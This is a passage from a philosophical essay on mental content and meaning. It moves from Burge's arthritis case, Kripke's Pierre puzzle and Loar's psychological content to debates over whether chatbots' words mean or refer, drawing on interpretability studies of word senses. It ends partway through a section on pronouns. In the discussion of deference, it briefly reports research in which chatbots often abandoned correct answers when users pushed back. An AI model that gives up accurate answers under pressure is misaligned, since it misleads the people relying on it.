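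1. A man has many true beliefs about arthritis, for example that he has had it for years and that it goes with stiff joints. He also believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints.
2. Now imagine a different community in which the man has the same body and the same inner life up to the moment when the doctor corrects him. There, people use the word "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments that includes the trouble in his thigh. They may have no word for arthritis in particular.
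3. In that community, the man has no beliefs about arthritis. He says "I have arthritis in my thigh" there too, but the belief he expresses is about the wider class of ailments, and it may well be true.
4. Nothing inside the man differs between the two situations. So, as McKinsey summarises the conclusion, the contents of his beliefs depend on his social and linguistic environment.

Externalism is the view that what words or thoughts are about depends partly on history and surroundings outside the head. Burge's version stresses the norms of the surrounding society, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls it social externalism. If Burge is right, people can have beliefs about arthritis while misunderstanding what arthritis is, as long as they belong to a community that uses the word properly.

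One might object at the first step that the man doesn't believe he has *arthritis* in his thigh. Perhaps he has his own concept, which covers ailments of both joints and thighs, and is expressing a true belief in the wrong words. He would then be like the person who asks for a tennis bat, except that he uses the wrong word every time.

The man's reaction to his doctor makes this less plausible. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* retells the story, he gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. Someone who had noticed that he was using a word in a private sense would more likely reply that his thigh has exactly the ailment he was talking about. The patient instead defers to others, using "arthritis" with whatever meaning it has for the people he got it from and letting the doctor correct him.

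The patient's deference is strong evidence about his *word*, but less clearly about his thought, since he could give up a sentence because the doctor knows better how to use it. Even the third step goes beyond plain observation of the imagined man. Burge himself calls it "an interpretation of the counterfactual case, or an addition to it", in a passage quoted by the MIT Open Learning Library.

### Pierre in London

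In *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979), Kripke described someone whose beliefs are hard to report even though he isn't confused about what any word means. Pierre grows up in France, speaks only French, and hears wonderful things about a city called "Londres". He says, "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without anyone translating for him. He concludes, "London is not pretty." He doesn't realise that Londres and London are the same city, so he still assents to the French sentence.

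People constantly rely on two principles when they report beliefs. Under the first, which Kripke calls *disquotation*, a normal speaker who on reflection sincerely assents to a sentence believes what it expresses. Under the second, *translation*, if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into another is also true. Applied to Pierre's French, the two principles imply that he believes London is pretty, but disquotation alone, applied to his English, implies that he believes London is not pretty.

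Every possible verdict is uncomfortable. If we ignore his French, we have to say that he has given up his old belief, though he insists that he hasn't changed his mind about anything. It would be worse to say that he never believed it, because then nobody could tell what Marie, a Frenchwoman who says "Londres est jolie", believes today until they knew whether she would someday move to England.

Suppose we ignore Pierre's English instead. Kripke imagines an electric shock that wipes out Pierre's French and all his memories of France. He would then be just like his neighbours, and we'd have to say he believes London isn't pretty. But a shock that only destroys memories can't give someone a new belief, so he must have had it before the shock. If we ignore both languages, we face both difficulties.

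The remaining possibility is that Pierre has both beliefs and contradicts himself. But Pierre may be a leading logician, and he still couldn't discover his mistake by logic alone, because he is missing a fact about geography.

A stricter version of disquotation makes things worse by adding that a speaker who isn't being reticent and doesn't assent to a sentence lacks the belief it expresses. Pierre doesn't assent to "London is pretty", so we now contradict ourselves by concluding that he both does and doesn't believe that London is pretty.

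Kripke argues that the puzzle doesn't depend on Pierre associating different descriptions with the two names, perhaps "the beautiful city I heard about" and "the ugly city where I live". Pierre might know Londres and London by exactly the same description, as the capital of England and the home of Buckingham Palace, and still suppose that "Angleterre" and "England" name two countries, and that "le Palais de Buckingham" is some other palace. The puzzle doesn't require two languages either. Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and later of a Polish statesman called Paderewski. He doubts that politicians have musical talent, so he doesn't realise that they are the same man.

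Kripke admitted that he had no firm view about how to solve the puzzle. He agreed that one can describe Pierre without paradox by saying that Pierre believes the city he calls "Londres" to be pretty and the city he calls "London" not to be. But that doesn't settle whether Pierre believes that *London* is pretty.

According to *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, David Lewis held that Pierre is truly reported both as believing that London is pretty and as believing that London is not pretty, but that he believes neither of the propositions expressed by "London is pretty" and "London is not pretty." This removes the contradiction from Pierre's mind, but it requires giving up the very natural assumption that the "that"-clause in a true belief report gives the exact content of the belief.

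### What a "that"-clause leaves open

In 1988 the philosopher Brian Loar used examples like that of Pierre to argue that two beliefs can differ in psychological content even when the reports of them use the same general term in their "that"-clauses and are otherwise alike. Psychological content, in his sense, captures how the thinker conceives things and what the thinker would infer from them. He distinguished it from social content, which depends on what words mean in the community.

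Kripke noticed that his puzzle also arises for words such as "rabbit", and this makes Loar's point easier to see. Suppose Pierre learned "lapin" from animals he saw in France and "rabbit" from animals he saw in England, and takes them for two similar species. He assents to "Les lapins sont timides" and to "Rabbits are timid." We would report both beliefs by saying that Pierre believes that rabbits are timid. But they are two beliefs, since he might give up the second and keep the first if a rabbit in England bit him. The report specifies which animals his beliefs are about, but not how he thinks of them.

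Loar also thought that different "that"-clauses could report beliefs with the same psychological content. Burge's patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh in one community but not in the other, so the reports of his belief must differ. But he has the same aches in both, expects the same things to help, and says the same sentences to himself. Loar accepted Burge's account of the reports but denied that it settled the man's psychological content. On Loar's view, the patient's belief has different social contents in the two communities, but the patient conceives of his ailment in the same way in both.

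If "that"-clauses don't capture psychological content, people must convey it some other way. Loar suggests in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content* that they typically do so "in the gaps between the words". Suppose someone tells you that Guido thinks the woman over there resembles Greta Garbo, while Guido is looking straight at her. You understand that he is thinking of her as he sees her, though the report has no words for this. Loar adds that a thinker could invent a word for such a way of thinking of something and use it in a "that"-clause about himself. The clause would still depend on the thinker already grasping that way of thinking.

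Burge's side can accept much of this. Pierre's case shows that a "that"-clause can leave out part of how someone thinks, but not that the missing part depends only on what is inside his head. Pierre got one way of thinking about London from hearsay in France and the other from living in an ugly neighbourhood, so an externalist can count both the difference and its source as part of his psychology. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* reports that Burge takes his thought experiments to undermine the idea that psychology can describe an individual's mental states without regard to the environment. He therefore doesn't regard social content as a label that other people attach to a thought already complete without it.

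According to the Notre Dame review, Burge showed that meanings *are* in the head, although which meanings they are depends partly on the outside world. A scar is on someone's skin, but only its history makes it a burn scar rather than a surgical one. In the same way, a thought could be entirely the patient's own and still be about arthritis only because of how the people around him speak.

Loar can still appeal to the patient's behaviour. In both communities the patient rubs his thigh, worries, and goes to the doctor for apparently the same reasons, and an explanation that mentions only social content would miss what the two cases have in common. Burge can answer that the patient also asks the doctor about *arthritis* and drops his belief when he learns what arthritis is, which is harder to explain without social content. Both replies have some force. Loar's weaker claim, that the same "that"-clause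 can cover different ways of thinking, survives Burge's objections. But his stronger claim, that there is a further content the patient has in both communities whatever the people around him mean, needs an argument beyond the examples of Pierre and the rabbits.

The disagreement affects what determines the thought in this last kind of gap, whereas in the other two it is mainly about what determines what the speaker said.

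| Gap | Example | What fixes what is said | What fixes the thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The doctor points at Jane's room | The gesture and the actual time, or on Kaplan's later view the speaker's intention | The patient and the hour the doctor has in mind |
| Word choice | "Tennis bat" | The word selected, for Stone and Stojnić; the word intended, for Kaplan | The message formed before word selection |
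| Way of conceiving | The arthritis patient, Pierre | What the words mean in the community | For Loar, the thinker's own conception as well as the community's usage; for Burge, a conception that itself depends on the surroundings |

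## The view that words without intentions say nothing

The arthritis patient, Pierre and the doctor with the stopped watch all had something in mind when they spoke, even when their words didn't match it. Some philosophers and linguists think a chatbot has nothing in mind, and conclude that its words mean nothing.

The current debate began when Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between a form, such as a written sentence, and the communicative intent behind it. A collection of texts contains the forms but not the intents, so in their view no amount of text is enough.

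They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at detecting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict one speaker's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in that person's place. Small talk goes well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus can send back vague praise, and she is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

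Today's chatbots answer questions about bears quite well. This weakens the octopus story as an argument, since the story is persuasive mostly because the octopus fails. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because on their definition even useful advice is meaningless if there is no intent behind it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach a similar conclusion without relying on the octopus's isolation. They accept that people can use the name "Aristotle" without having had contact with him. They think a language model lacks the intentions that literal meaning requires.

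### Which bat Sita means

Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The form "bat" belongs to two words, one for an animal and one for sports equipment, and it seems natural that Sita's intention determines which she used. But one might think that her hearers could determine this instead, by choosing the reading that fits the situation.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a case in which Sita mistakes a cricket bat for the animal and says that a bat is stuck in the window. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they understand her as saying that a cricket bat is stuck there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If it is false, she said that an animal was stuck in the window, although nobody could reasonably have interpreted her that way.

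They add that if Sita couldn't tell which kind of bat it was, it would be very odd for her to say the sentence. She could say it comfortably only when passing on someone else's remark, as in "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Then the first speaker's intention would determine which kind of bat was meant, and Sita might not know what she had reported.

Pronouns cause the same trouble:

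> Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses.

Most readers assume that Maya is wearing the glasses. But if they know that Sita has poor eyesight and can see distant things only with her red glasses on, they can easily assume that Sita is wearing them. Maya might also be wearing Sita's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if a language model outputs these sentences without intending any of the readings, there is no fact of the matter about what it said. They say the same about "tall" when nothing determines what the comparison is with.

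They allow an exception for "tall" when the model takes the comparison from the user's prompt. For example, a user who asks whether a boy is tall *for his age* has supplied the comparison. This exception matters more than they suggest, because chatbots mostly answer questions.

The verdict about Sita's bat is plausible, but it doesn't show that her *intention* settled which word she used. She also selected the word for the animal from memory, and Stone and Stojnić think that this selection determines the word. Her intention and her selection matched, so her case can't show which one determines the word. They differ when the quiz contestant says "rats" while intending to say "cats", and there the intention doesn't seem to determine the word. The doctor's instruction about Room 9 also had a content he didn't intend. Sita's case is good evidence that meaning depends on how a speaker produced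 a sentence as well as on how hearers take it, but the relevant part of the process may not be an intention.

### From ambiguous words to all words

Even if intentions settle which bat Sita means, a chatbot could still say something with words that aren't ambiguous. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore give a more general argument:

1. Sounds and marks have no meaning by themselves. Any set of them could belong to infinitely many possible languages.
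2. Conventions give them their standing meanings, and conventions are arbitrary. "Awful" and "bully" once meant something else.
3. People can communicate in a language only if speakers and hearers reliably arrive at the same interpretation.
4. The speaker's intention determines which conventions apply on a given occasion. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English.

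On this view, a speaker needs an intention to express something and some beliefs about what her words mean and how others will take them. Intention alone isn't enough. Sita can't say the sentence to Canadians in Toronto and mean the back of a car, because she has no reason to expect them to understand.

The fourth step is the weak one. "Boot" is also ambiguous, this time between two dialects, so it shows at most that an intention is necessary where two sets of conventions compete. When someone writes to a chatbot in English and gets an English reply, it isn't obvious that any competition remains. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that infinitely many *possible* languages always compete, but a human speaker doesn't rule those out one by one either. Presumably, having learned English from people who spoke it rules them out for her, and a language model's words also come from people who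 wrote English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that such a history matters but maintain that a speaker must also intend to go along with it.

### Intentions that take no thought

One might object that this view makes talking too intellectual, since a small child uses words competently without having any concept of a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the necessary beliefs and intentions can be implicit. An explicit belief is made up of concepts and the believer can put it into words, while an implicit belief shows in what a person does, though she may be unable to state it.

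On their account, Sita's implicit beliefs about English consist in having concepts that correspond to the words she understands. For "bat", she has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. Her implicit intention consists in the fact that a thought explains her words. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", she intends to communicate that an animal is stuck there.

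This is a good answer for the child, but it also gives the chatbot an easier standard to meet. Grice's speaker had to intend her audience to recognise her intention, whereas Sita now needs little more than an inner state with the right content that explains what she says. A language model could meet this standard if it had different inner states for the two bats, with the right contents, and those states explained its output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer several reasons for thinking that language models don't meet it.

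### Tokens that cut across words

A language model receives tokens rather than words. Before training, a program called a tokeniser builds a stock of tokens, often by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging sequences that occur frequently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain that the stock for English will probably include "ee" and "ea" but not "aa". A tokeniser can split words in strange places. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), a study that tries to work out from brain recordings what people are reading, mentions that the tokeniser of the language model Llama-3.1 splits "corkscrew" into "c", "orks" and "crew" rather than "cork" and "screw".

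Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that the network loses even the information about which units are meaningful. But the tokens remain in order, and anyone with the list could rebuild the text exactly. The printed page doesn't mark the boundary between "cork" and "screw" either. Stone and Stojnić compare the tokens to speech, which reaches the ear as a continuous stream. "I want a racket" can sound the same as "I want to rack it", said by someone setting up a game of pool. Hearers have to infer where words begin and end, and nobody concludes from this that they don't know any words. A network could likewise recover words from fragments, and how the text is split doesn't show that it fails to.

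Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that engineers can train the same kind of network on images, proteins or the brain activity of a fish. They conclude that such a network can't know it is dealing with language. That fairly describes the design before training. But the chatbot is the trained network, and a network trained on English has very different weights from one trained on proteins.

### One vector for both bats

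A more serious argument is that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to the mammal or the sports equipment. If the network had only that vector, no state in it could correspond to only one of Sita's two concepts.

The claim is true only of the first layer, where a form has the same vector in every context. Attention then gives it different vectors in different contexts. Stone and Stojnić describe how training produces this difference. The training algorithm changes the weights so that the word's vector helps predict sporting words when "racket" occurs near "tennis" and "serve", and words about noise when it occurs near "din" and "banging". The vectors for the two kinds of occurrence gradually move apart.

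In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) examined this in GPT-2-Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, which range from 117 million to 32 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of sentences that use the same word in two senses, such as "The cat chased the mouse across the kitchen floor" and "I need to replace the batteries in my wireless mouse". After checks, each model was left with 156 to 167 pairs with unrelated senses and 86 to 94 with related senses, like those of "mouse".

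At each layer they measured how far apart the two vectors for the shared word were, using the cosine distance

$$d(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

This is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. They also measured how much the predictions for the next token differed:

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

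Here *P* and *Q* are the two lists of probabilities, and *D* is 0 if they are identical. Suppose the model gives "squeaked" a probability of 0.9 and "clicked" 0.1 after one "mouse", and the reverse after the other. Then *D* is about 1.76 with natural logarithms.

In all three models, the vectors for the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, but the predictions differed most in the final layers. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) warns that a researcher who compared only the last vectors could easily miss the difference between the senses.

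Scott and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect the output. They took the vector for the shared word from one sentence in a pair, inserted it at the same place in the other, and let the network finish its calculation. They used 66 to 86 pairs in which the word had unrelated senses and 25 to 36 in which the senses were related. They report that the late-layer vectors determined the predictions even though they looked more alike. This is less surprising at the last layer, since the network computes the next token directly from that vector.

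There are two reasons for caution. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs for which a model's predictions already differed, so the results show how models separate senses when they do, but not how often. Some of the sample sentences are also poorly suited to the purpose. These networks use only earlier words, so the vector for "bank" must be identical in "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The "mouse" pair is better because the cat and the batteries are mentioned before the word "mouse".

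Still, a language model can have different states for the two senses of "bat", rather than one vector for both, and those states influence what it outputs. Attention can also connect a pronoun with the noun it refers to, such as "it" with "class" in Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy". A network could therefore be in different states for different readings of the sentence about the red glasses.

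Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that such states only distinguish text containing "tennis" from text containing "din", and aren't about rackets or noise. They also maintain that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations, and that a model trained on English*, an imaginary language with the grammar of English but different meanings, would end up with the same weights. But that argument is about whether anything gives the states one content rather than another, and it would apply even if every sense of every word had its own vector.

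### Does training to predict produce only a predictor?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Sita, who is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She thinks of the two places, remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street, and says so because she believes it. They argue that a language model has only information about which tokens tend to follow "Ja", "ck" and "son", and no memories of either place. Since it is trained only to predict tokens, they say, any implicit beliefs it has must be about correlations between tokens, and any implicit intention must be to predict the next one.

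Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, makes a more careful argument of this kind. Her Functioning Criterion says that if a system understands meanings, those meanings must causally explain how it works. She thinks language models probably fail this test. "Policeman" and "man" occur in similar sentences, such as "The policeman found the suspect" and "The man found the suspect", so a model that learns to predict neighbouring words will give them similar vectors. These vectors reflect where the words occur. They are useful because people put words with related meanings in similar places, but nothing in the model needs to be sensitive to the meanings themselves. Titus calls this the Statistical Hypothesis and considers it the better explanation because the models are optimised to predict text.

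The inference about Jackson Heights seems to commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because it treats the training objective as a full account of what the model does. Predicting well can require a system to do other things. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the next word should be "are" and not "is", although the nearest noun is singular. A model can get this right reliably only if it keeps track of the subject. Millière and Buckner report that when experimenters erased information about singular and plural from a model's inner states, the model became worse at making verbs agree. Such a model predicts the next word partly by tracking grammatical number.

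Titus doesn't commit the fallacy so plainly. She uses the training objective to argue that one explanation is more plausible than another, not to rule the other out, and she agrees that experiments on a network's inner workings are a promising way to find out which is right. She judges that one such experiment, on an older model called BERT, didn't provide strong evidence of sensitivity to meaning. The swaps by Scott and colleagues also examine inner workings, and they show that the difference between two senses has effects. But Titus could still say that the network is only distinguishing two patterns of occurrence. She cares most about whether the explanation ever involves a river or a bank account, and an experiment that compares words only with other words can't establish that.

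Hattiangadi and Schoubye's description of training is also incomplete. They write that fine-tuning works in much the same way as pretraining, only with more specialised data. This is true when engineers train a model on sample replies, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own reply and receives a score for it, so there is no given next word to predict.

### A random choice of words

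Sita might say "Take the F" or "The F will get you there", but all her options express the same proposition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a language model chooses its tokens partly at random, and that its options needn't have any content in common. It may give contradictory answers to the same question on different occasions.

The setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw is called temperature. If two tokens originally have the probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, then at temperature *T* the ratio between them becomes

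$$\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{1/T}$$

In the invented figures for the question about Spain, "Madrid" had a probability of 0.80 and "Barcelona" 0.005, a ratio of 160 to 1. A temperature of 0.7, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention as a good setting, raises the ratio to about 1,400 to 1, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 13 to 1.

The random draw can therefore produce "Barcelona", but the network determines how likely that is. If the network heavily favours replies with the same content, however they are worded, something in the network explains why, and it might be what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention. Their objection would be much stronger if "Madrid" and "Barcelona" were equally likely, because nothing in the network would then explain why the reply named one city rather than the other.

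Engineers can also set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Hattiangadi and Schoubye surely wouldn't agree that this gives the words meaning. The randomness therefore adds little to their case, which must rest on their other arguments.

### Rewards and intentions

Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have intentions, partly because training scores texts and not propositions. They also argue that an intention is more than an aim. A traveller who has decided to take the F train stops comparing routes, even though she might miss a faster one. Philosophers such as Michael Bratman explain intentions as commitments of this kind, which are useful to creatures with limited time and attention. It isn't clear to Stone and Stojnić that a system trained to choose whatever scores best is committed to anything.

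But a chatbot doesn't normally use its scores when it replies. The model that assigns them is used during training, and the trained network usually runs without it afterwards. Researchers have to study the network itself to find out whether it has selected an answer before it begins a sentence.

The point about texts and propositions is also weaker than it was. Developers now often train step-by-step reasoning models by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems and programs that pass their tests. A model that just tended to produce the word "yes" would do badly, and two differently worded solutions with the same correct answer would do equally well. The reward therefore depends much more on the content of the answer. It still doesn't depend on whether any reader recognises an intention, so it gives little reason to think that the model has intentions of the kind Grice described.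 It is more relevant to the implicit intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require, which don't involve thinking about the reader.

### Images and tools

Bender and Koller's argument was about systems trained only on form, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely partly on the premise that language models learn only from text. Many current chatbots also process images. If a photograph shows a cricket bat stuck in Sita's window, it can cause such a chatbot to say so. The chatbot's word "bat" is then connected to a particular bat in a way that the octopus's messages never were.

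Titus argues that training on images doesn't help, because a system trained on images and captions has still only learned which pictures go with which words, so the Statistical Hypothesis applies to it too. Millière and Buckner also doubt that images are crucial, but for nearly the opposite reason. They cite an argument by Dimitri Mollo and Millière that posttraining can select a model's inner states for their contribution to factually accurate answers, and so give those states the function of carrying information about the world. A model could acquire such states from text alone, and might not acquire them even if it were trained on images.

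In the subway example, a chatbot with a search engine can look up the trains and change its answer if the F isn't running, so it no longer matters much whether it has any memories of Jackson Heights. Stone and Stojnić reply that retrieved pages and written-out reasoning constrain what a chatbot produces without making it any better at recognising what the user needs to know. That seems too sweeping for a system that asks whether the traveller can manage stairs before it recommends a station. But people could disagree about whether such a question shows an intention, just as they disagree about whether the answer does.

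### Ersatz meaning

Anyone who holds that chatbots' words mean nothing has to explain why they seem to mean something and why people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawls across some sand and happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". The ant hasn't said anything. But if Sita sees the trail, she automatically reads it as a sentence and takes "bat" to mean either the animal or the sports equipment. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker of English wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that readers attribute through this pretence *ersatz* meaning, and they think chatbots' output has only this kind.

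Ersatz meaning can be useful. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The user takes "bat" to refer to an animal, because only that reading makes the reply relevant and likely to teach her something. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, there is no fact about what "bat" meant in the reply. A user who thought of baseball bats wouldn't, strictly speaking, have *misunderstood* it, but only chosen an unhelpful interpretation. This is hard to accept, because most people would say she had misread the answer.

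Another difference between the two cases is that the user learns something about bats, while Sita learns nothing about the window from the ant's trail, however well she pretends. The pretence doesn't explain this difference, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye can point out that the chatbot's output depends on texts that people wrote about bats. A thermometer likewise gives people knowledge without asserting anything. The comparison is reasonable, but it means that ersatz meaning explains only why the reply *seems* meaningful, not why it is reliable.

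"Pretence" may not be the right word either. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud, and call it linguistic pareidolia. People may respond to a chatbot as if it had a mind even when they know it is a program. Someone pretending can usually stop, but a person who sees a face in a cloud can't easily stop seeing it. Freire and colleagues add that this tendency doesn't make every attribution of a mental state to a machine wrong. Similarly, people's disposition to see faces doesn't mean that every face they see is an illusion.

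Stone and Stojnić complain that talk of merely apparent meaning is cumbersome. A critic couldn't say that a chatbot had made a false claim about an essay, only that it had produced text that readers tend to take as a false claim. They also think the view would wrongly count the doctor's misdirected text message as only apparently meaningful, though the doctor at least intended to tell *somebody* something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that on their view a chatbot's reply isn't testimony, so someone who learns from it that bats can fly hasn't taken anyone's word for it. They leave open what justifies her belief.

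## The view that words keep their public meaning whoever produces them

Some philosophers think that a chatbot's word "bat" means what it means when anyone else uses it, which would make it easier to explain how people learn about bats from a chatbot. They usually start with names, because Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that people need to know very little to use one. On his account, parents name a baby, friends pick up the name from them, and strangers pick it up from the friends. Anyone further along this chain who uses the name refers to that baby, even if most of what they believe about the name's bearer is wrong.

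### Luke and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe Luke, a student who has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads, in a one-sentence article, that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

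Hilary Putnam made the same point about ordinary nouns. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", the remark is false, so the word "beech" means beeches even when this speaker uses it. Like Burge's arthritis patient, such speakers defer to people who know better.

Putnam also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both use the word "water" in the same sentences and have the same beliefs about how the liquid looks and tastes. But on Earth the word refers to H₂O and on Twin Earth to XYZ, because those are the liquids people on each planet have been talking about.

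Luke said something about Peano, but ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand wouldn't have. Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by where the name came from. Luke got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano, and the ants didn't get it from anyone. Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference, because he knows hardly anything about Peano and what he thinks he knows fits someone else.

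A language model trained on the same article got the name from the same source as Luke. Sceptics object that the model received only strings of symbols, and that the form of a string can't determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen agree about form, but argue that the strings in the training data also have a history. The string "Peano" is in the corpus because people wrote about Peano, whether or not the model has access to that history. Luke doesn't know the history either, and has false beliefs about it.

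They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think this depends on whether a model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, and they argue only that the obvious reasons to deny that it does are weak. For example, membership might require drawing some of the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but language models are best at connections between words. It also doesn't matter much that a model learns from many communities at once. This could make some of its words indeterminate, but people also learn from more than one community.

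The argument may not require membership of a community. A dictionary doesn't belong to one, but its words still refer. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether the model refers to Peano and ask only whether its *words* do, and the right kind of history might be enough for words to refer.

### Napoleon the aardvark

On Kripke's account, a name's reference passes along the chain only if people who pick up the name intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he wouldn't be talking about the emperor. Sceptics such as Gary Ostertag, Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply this condition to language models, arguing that if a model can't intend to keep a name's reference, the chain ends at the training data.

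The aardvark example doesn't quite establish Kripke's condition, though. The owner doesn't intend to keep the old reference, but he also intends to name a pet, and either fact could explain why he isn't talking about the emperor. A better test would be someone with neither intention. The child who reads the sentence about Madrid off a card without knowing English comes close, and the name she reads out surely still refers to Madrid. This suggests that a name keeps its reference unless somebody does something to change it. A defender of Kripke's condition could reply that the child has at least the very modest intention of reading out what is on the card.

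Mandelkern and Linzen think that any intention the chain requires must be modest. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote them as describing a general intention to be part of a linguistic community, which many speakers couldn't put into words. Mandelkern and Linzen have no clear argument that models can have such an intention, and know of none that models can't.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention might determine which language someone is speaking but not which kind of bat she means. On their account of deference, a reader who learns the name "Peano" from a webpage acquires a concept of Peano, which explains how she uses the name. If she later called her aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept for that use. They think models have nothing like this, but one could check whether a network goes into different states when "Napoleon" refers to the emperor and when it refers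 to a pet that a user has just mentioned. The experiment by Scott and colleagues on words like "mouse" makes such a difference quite likely, although they didn't test names.

Other philosophers keep the chain but replace the intention with something else. Steffen Koch (2025) replaces it with the design of the language model. This has some appeal, because developers build these systems to use words as people do, and training corrects a network that keeps predicting "termites" after "Napoleon invaded". But such a general purpose has the same limitation as a general intention. It may explain why "Napoleon" in the output is a name that people already use, but not which of two Napoleons it refers to. The developers don't settle that either, since they don't choose the words of any particular reply.

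Jessica Pepp (2025) holds that repeating a name is enough to refer to its bearer. Her view fits the child with the card well, but it needs an account of what counts as repeating. The ants' trail matches Luke's sentence letter for letter without repeating it. A network may build "Peano" from two tokens that also occur in other words, and it repeats the name only if earlier uses of the name explain why it combined them. They seem to, since the model would have spelled the name differently if everyone else had.

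Emma Borg (2025) appeals to deference to the community. In people, the clearest sign of deference is that they accept correction, as the arthritis patient does. Chatbots also accept correction, but too easily. Stone and Stojnić cite research from 2024 in which chatbots frequently gave up correct answers when users challenged them. The patient gives way to his doctor because the doctor knows what arthritis is, whereas a system that gives way to everybody isn't deferring to the people who know. One could reply that a model is tied to experts by how it learned the word, whatever it does in an argument. But then deference is little more than having learned the word from the community, and Borg's answer comes close to Pepp's.

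### Words that a process selects

Stone and Stojnić's account of words helps explain what repeating a word involves. They think, as the "tennis bat" example illustrated, that which word a speaker has produced depends on which entry in the mental lexicon the speaker selected. Each entry also has a history. Somebody coins a word, and other people hear it, infer that it is new to them and store it. Two utterances contain the same word if the entries behind them go back to the same coining. "Racket" for the sports equipment and "racket" for a noise are different words because the first goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the second goes back to a Middle English imitation of the sound.

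On this account, the aardvark's owner has coined a new name with the same spelling as the old one, rather than given the old name a new meaning. Stone and Stojnić point out that "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't mean that the emperor lost the battle and the aardvark needs the bath. If they are right, the example isn't relevant to Kripke's condition, because coining a new word doesn't show what it takes to go on using an old one.

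Stone and Stojnić hold that language models also select words, and that the states they use to do so derive from people's uses of those words. They allow for exceptions. Researchers have found "glitch tokens" that make a model behave erratically when included in a prompt, and the output might then contain a different word from the one it seems to contain, or no word.

A word selected by a system has its ordinary meaning whether or not the system intends it to. Stone and Stojnić hold that it is enough for chatbots to act in accord with the conventions of English. They don't claim that chatbots take part in those conventions, since on standard accounts that would require chatbots to coordinate intentionally with others. Similarly, a chess program doesn't intend to follow the rules of chess, but people are entitled to treat its output as moves.

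The chess program is a good comparison, but its output counts as a move only because people play chess and have agreed what the symbols on the screen stand for. So someone's intentions still seem to matter indirectly, much as Grice thought they did for traffic lights. Stone and Stojnić can accept this, because the history they require consists largely of things people did. They deny only that the system producing the words must have intentions of its own.

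### Pronouns without intentions

A word's standing meaning doesn't settle whom "she" refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye concluded that if a model wrote the sentences about Sita, Maya and the red glasses without any intention, there would be no fact about who was wearing them. Stone and Stojnić think that the rules of the language settle what a pronoun refers to, even for human speakers. Their account works roughly like this:

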